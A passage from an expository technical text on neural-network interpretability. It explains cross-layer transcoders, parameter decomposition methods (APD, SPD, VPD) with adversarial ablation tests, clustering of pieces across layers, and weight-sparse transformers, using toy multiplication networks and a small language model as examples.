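CLTs replace only the MLPs, so an attribution graph includes the information that attention heads move between tokens but does not explain why the heads attend to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made the graphs essentially useless. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by induction. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model found that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

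An attribution graph for the two-layer multiplier of Bai and colleagues could show features for the stored digit pairs contributing to the running value, but not why the second layer's heads fetch those pairs or why they fetch different ones for the next digit. Selecting the right pairs for each digit is a large part of the long multiplication algorithm.

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream describes what attention writes there, but not how the attention pattern formed. To explain the pattern, a method has to consider pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token, because how well they match determines how strongly one token attends to the other. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens in each head. Several heads may also perform a function together, in which case the pattern of any single head could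 be misleading. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their software and list attention attribution among the next steps.

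## Splitting the weights into mechanisms that may cross layers

A transcoder learns new functions that imitate a network's MLPs, and researchers then have to check whether the network computes anything similar. Parameter decomposition works with the network's own weights instead. It treats all the weights as one long vector, θ, and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

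Each P is a parameter component. It has an entry for every weight in the network, and its nonzero entries can be in any layer. Such a sum can be written in many ways, and researchers look for one in which the network needs only a few components on any given input.

### A component with weights in three layers

The scattered multiplication table contains a component of this kind. Its 12 neurons, four per layer, each write to the coordinates of four problems, using 48 output weights in total. Suppose we divide only these 48 weights and leave the rest of the network alone.

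| | Divided by neuron | Divided by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 12 | 16 |
| Weights in each component | 4, all in one layer | 3, one in each layer |
| Components needed for 7 × 8 | 3 | 1 |

In the second division, the component for 7 × 8 contains the three weights that write to that problem's coordinate. They bring the coordinate to 1, so 56 scores at least 1. The other 15 components cannot raise any other answer's score above 2/3. Switching them on, off or partly on in any combination can change some scores, but the answer remains 56. The component for 7 × 8 crosses all three layers, with a third of it in each.

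### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method for finding such components, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It has three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, since different weights can produce the same outputs.
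- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any input.
- **Simplicity:** each component spans as few layers as possible, and as few directions as possible within each layer.

The last two criteria follow from the idea that the best description is the shortest. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and each component adds α bits for each unit of its matrices' rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it reads, and the researcher chooses the constant α. For 7 × 8, the division by neuron takes 3 log₂ 12 + 3α bits, or about 10.8 + 3α. The division by problem takes log₂ 16 + 3α bits, or 4 + 3α, so the component that crosses layers gives the shorter description.

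Gradient descent cannot minimise these counts directly, so APD uses approximations. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on an input and estimate how much each component matters. For each output, multiply the gradient for every weight by the component's entry for that weight, and add up the results. The component's score is the root mean square of these sums over all outputs.
2. Add up only the components with the highest scores, and run the network again with the resulting weights.
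3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses. The first is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all components, and the second is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The third penalises the singular values of the active components' matrices, which favours low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a small network that spreads its computation across two layers. The network had 100 inputs, each nonzero in 1% of cases, and had to return xᵢ + max(0, xᵢ) for every input xᵢ. It had only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs, which was too few for each input's function to have its own. The researchers measured a neuron's role in a function by multiplying how strongly the neuron read that input by how strongly it wrote to the matching output.

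APD found components that each closely matched the computation for one input and used the neurons most important to that computation in both layers. As a check, Braun and colleagues switched off half the components at random. The output hardly changed if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but changed a lot if any of them were switched off.

The results were less clean than for a similar network with one MLP. Some components handled two inputs, and some inputs needed several components. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer fixed most of these problems. The experiment is good evidence that APD can recover cross-layer superposition. It is weaker evidence about multi-step circuits, because each function needs only one nonlinear step and the comparison covered only the direct route from input to neuron to output.

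A second test used a hand-built network much like Bushnaq's scattering construction. It computed four curves, each with ten neurons placed at random in two layers. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one curve, but some ended up in the wrong component. This was the best of many runs, and small changes to the settings led to very different results.

One possible cause is the simplicity penalty, which adds up the ranks of separate matrices. If all 12 neurons of the multiplication table were in one layer, the three weights for 7 × 8 would have rank one. Spread over three layers, they have a total rank of three, so the penalty is three times as large for the same computation. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD still slightly favours components in fewer layers.

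### Smaller pieces and random ablations

Every APD component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for anything but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, describing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, so the method can still separate mechanisms in superposition.

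Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces the gradient scores with a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which a small network learns to predict for each piece on each input. A value of 1 means the piece is needed, and 0 means it can be removed. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0, so g should stay high only for pieces whose removal would change the output.

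The random strengths guard against a kind of cheating that Braun and colleagues had already described. Suppose the toy multiplier's stream has a coordinate that always equals 1. We could invent 81 pieces that read this coordinate, one for each problem, and have each write its problem's product to P. An 82nd piece subtracts 2,025, the sum of all 81 products. These 82 pieces cancel out, so the full set still adds up to the real weights. For 7 × 8, we could then claim that the network needs only the piece that writes 56.

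Switching off everything else gives 56, which seems to support the claim. If the other pieces were unneeded, turning some of them back on would do no harm, but turning on the piece for 6 × 9 adds 54 and makes the answer 110. Setting the other pieces to random strengths reveals this problem almost immediately.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Braun and colleagues had used, and in a deeper cross-layer model that APD could not handle. But each SPD piece belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the pieces to identify a mechanism that crosses layers. In the toy models, the right groups were known in advance. The results show that SPD finds suitable pieces in each layer, but not whether it could discover which pieces belong together.

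### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

Testing at random strengths can miss errors that cancel on average. Suppose that of 100 pieces judged unneeded, 50 each add 0.05 to P and the other 50 each subtract 0.05. P is correct when all 100 are on or all are off. At random strengths the typical error is only about 0.14, so rounding P nearly always gives the right answer. But if we turn on only the 50 that add, P rises by 2.5.

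*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which uses gradients to search for the strengths that damage the output most, within the limits set by the importances. It then trains the pieces and importances to withstand both these strengths and random ones. VPD also penalises pieces that the network needs often, because otherwise a single rank-one piece can combine unrelated mechanisms.

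They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. Of the pieces VPD produced, the model used about 10,000, and it needed an average of 205 of those (2.1%) at each token. This description is compact but approximate. With every piece below an importance of 0.1 switched off, the loss was 2.95, compared with 2.71 for the original model, which had already reached 2.95 after about 11% of its training.

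The decomposition was also only partly robust. The next table shows how far the adversary could move the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. For comparison, setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable. The example with 100 pieces suggests that this is because features in superposition always interfere a little, and a strong enough adversary can make many small disturbances add up. But this leaves no clear standard for how much robustness is enough.

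### Comparison with transcoders

The same study trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs on the model and replaced all four MLPs with each kind of substitute. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the model's loss less than either kind of transcoder, regardless of how the researchers counted the units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to match each MLP's activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

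VPD was also less prone than transcoders to splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones. As the number of available pieces grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

A VPD piece also can't write a later layer's output directly, as a first-layer CLT feature did in the XOR network, because a piece of a first-layer matrix can write only where that matrix writes. The XOR network's second-layer neuron stays at 0 if we switch off the weights through which it reads the first layer. Those weights must therefore count as needed whenever the neuron fires, so the description keeps both steps.

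### Attention shared among heads

CLTs leave attention patterns unexplained, but VPD splits the attention matrices in the same way as the other weight matrices. Splitting the query and key matrices turns the attention score into a sum, with one term for each pair of query and key pieces. Each term depends on how active the two pieces are and how well they match at the distance between the two tokens.

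In the second of the four layers, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also give it noticeable attention. A study that treated each head as a unit might call that one head a "previous-token head" and overlook the others. VPD found one query piece and one key piece that several heads share. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query pieces made no visible difference. The heads seem to collect largely different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses several of them.

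This result shows that the method can recover a mechanism that crosses one of the architecture's boundaries, although not a boundary between layers, since these heads are all in one layer. The same approach could help explain why the second layer's heads in Bai and colleagues' two-layer multiplier fetch particular pairs of digits, which is still an open question.

### Circuits that pass ordinary tests

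Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the pieces behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces, or circuit, that preserved this prediction, once with all other pieces switched off and once with the others set to random and adversarial strengths. The first search kept six pieces and the second kept 150. They tested both circuits in three ways.

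| Strength of the pieces outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit shows where the support for "her" comes from. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and another detects a verb that may precede a pronoun. The circuit also works when "princess" is replaced with "lady". But it predicts "her" with more confidence than the full model does, because it leaves out everything that supports other words. It also leaves out the parts that suppress those words, so it doesn't explain why the full model predicts "her" over them.

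Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects any search that selects part of a network by masking the rest without an adversary, including much of the work on circuit discovery. Hanna and colleagues, for example, measure faithfulness under only one of the many possible settings for the edges outside a circuit.

The adversarial test can combine pieces in ways that no prompt would, so it can count a part as needed even if that part matters only in those combinations. The 150-piece circuit may therefore include parts that do little in a normal run. It is still incomplete by the adversarial standard, however, since the probability drops from 0.586 to 0.443.

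A second example shows layers working in sequence. After "<u, v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) carries information about the opening bracket to the last token. This appears to help trigger a query in layer 2 that looks for an opening bracket and retrieves its exact type. Ablating the attention output pieces at the last token reduced the probability to 0.015 when done in layer 1 and to 0.02 when done in layer 2.

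Those ablations show that both layers matter, which would also be true if they worked in parallel. The evidence that one layer passes information to the other comes from gradients between pieces, which can misjudge the size of an effect. Ordinary masking, which turns off everything outside the circuit, would have hidden even layer 1's role. Removing the same layer 1 pieces from the circuit left the probability near 1.000 under ordinary masking, but reduced it to 0.021 under the adversary.

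### Joining pieces across layers

APD could in principle learn a component that crosses layers. To save memory, SPD and VPD were designed without this ability, so they need a second step that groups the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering procedure for VPD but rarely used it, because most pieces made sense on their own. One group in the bracket circuit crosses layers. It responds to opening angle brackets and consists of one piece in layer 1's attention and two in layer 2's.

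A method presented at a 2026 workshop centers on this step. It groups pieces from different layers when their importances are correlated, meaning the network tends to need them on the same inputs. Merging two pieces can shorten the description length that motivated APD, because the group takes one label instead of two. This saves about log₂ C bits on every input that needs both pieces but wastes α bits on every input that needs only one.

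Whether this recovers the right mechanism depends on how the first step divided each layer. In the scattered multiplication table, there are again two ways to split the 48 output weights into rank-one pieces.

| | One piece per neuron | One piece per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces needed for each problem | 3 | 3 |
| Problems that need a given piece | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Correlation between pieces needed for 7 × 8 | 0 | 1 |

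Both divisions use three pieces for every problem, one per layer, so SPD's penalty on importance does not favour either. If the first step produces one piece per neuron, clustering by correlation finds nothing. Any two neurons in different layers are both needed for exactly one of the 16 problems, as expected for two unrelated pieces that are each needed a quarter of the time. If the first step produces one piece per weight, the three pieces for 7 × 8 are always needed together, so clustering recovers the whole component.

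Averaged over the 16 problems, VPD's penalty on frequent use is about 7.0 with one piece per neuron and 3.0 with one piece per weight. The lower penalty favors one piece per weight but may not decide the outcome, because that division preserves only the answer, while one piece per neuron reproduces all the scores exactly.

Even a correct cluster does not show how its layers work together. The importances of its pieces can be perfectly correlated in both a multi-step circuit and cross-layer superposition, so a researcher would still have to block what the earlier layers pass to the later ones to tell the two apart.

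### Objections

Scale is the most practical objection. Llama 3 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model that VPD decomposed, and none of these three studies covers a network that multiplies numbers. Braun and colleagues reply that the alternatives may take as much compute, since a full account based on dictionaries needs a dictionary for every layer as well as the connections between them. The research moved from toy networks to a small language model in 16 months, which suggests that the compute required can fall further.

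A deeper objection is that the methods assume sparse use. They separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because a network that used everything on every input would have no separable parts. But a network trained only to multiply may come close to that. The toy multiplier's MLP reads the digits a and b through weights that we can divide in two ways:

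- One piece reads a + b and the other reads a − b.
- One piece reads a and the other reads b.

Both divisions split the same weights into two rank-one pieces. The first matches the algorithm, which squares the sum and the difference of the digits. It is also more minimal, but only because a − b is zero when the digits are equal, which makes the a − b piece unnecessary on 9 of the 81 problems. If the two digits always differed, minimality would give no reason to choose the algorithm's steps over the raw digits.

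The methods can represent mechanisms that are almost always active, such as the pieces for previous-token attention, which the network needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But they cannot reliably divide such a mechanism into its steps. Braun and colleagues might not count this as a failure, because by their definition a set of weights that the network only ever uses as a whole is one mechanism. In a language model, the methods might be able to separate multiplication from grammar. Finding out how the model computes partial products and carries would require more, perhaps problems that need some steps and not others, such as products without carries.

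Redundancy is also still a problem. In the earlier example where layers X and Y both compute 7 × 8, an adversary can weaken either layer without changing the answer, as long as the other stays intact. Under the minimality criterion, one layer then counts as needed and the other as removable, but the choice between them is arbitrary. ACDC had the same problem because its result depended on the order of the tests.

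All three methods also assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. This is consistent with current theories of computation in superposition, and Braun and colleagues found it approximately true in their toy networks, but they say that whether it holds in larger models is an empirical question.

### Training with few weights from the start

Researchers can train a network to have few nonzero weights, instead of dividing dense weights after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything unnecessary for a particular task. The remaining circuit was often small enough to read directly, without a dictionary or a decomposition.

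Sparser models are less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Having few nonzero weights also doesn't guarantee that each one has a simple explanation. In a July 2026 study, between 12% and 31% of the weights had one short description.

Sparse weights make each step of an algorithm easier to see, but the steps can still be spread across layers. In one of the circuits that Gao and colleagues found, the model closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in layer 0 detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head in layer 10 copies the type to the end of the string. The head uses the neurons' output, so these steps could not all happen at once.

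Sparsity gives no reason to put parallel work in a single layer either. The scattered multiplication table has 96 nonzero weights between its neurons and the stream, eight for each of its 12 neurons, and it would still have 96 if all the neurons were in one layer.
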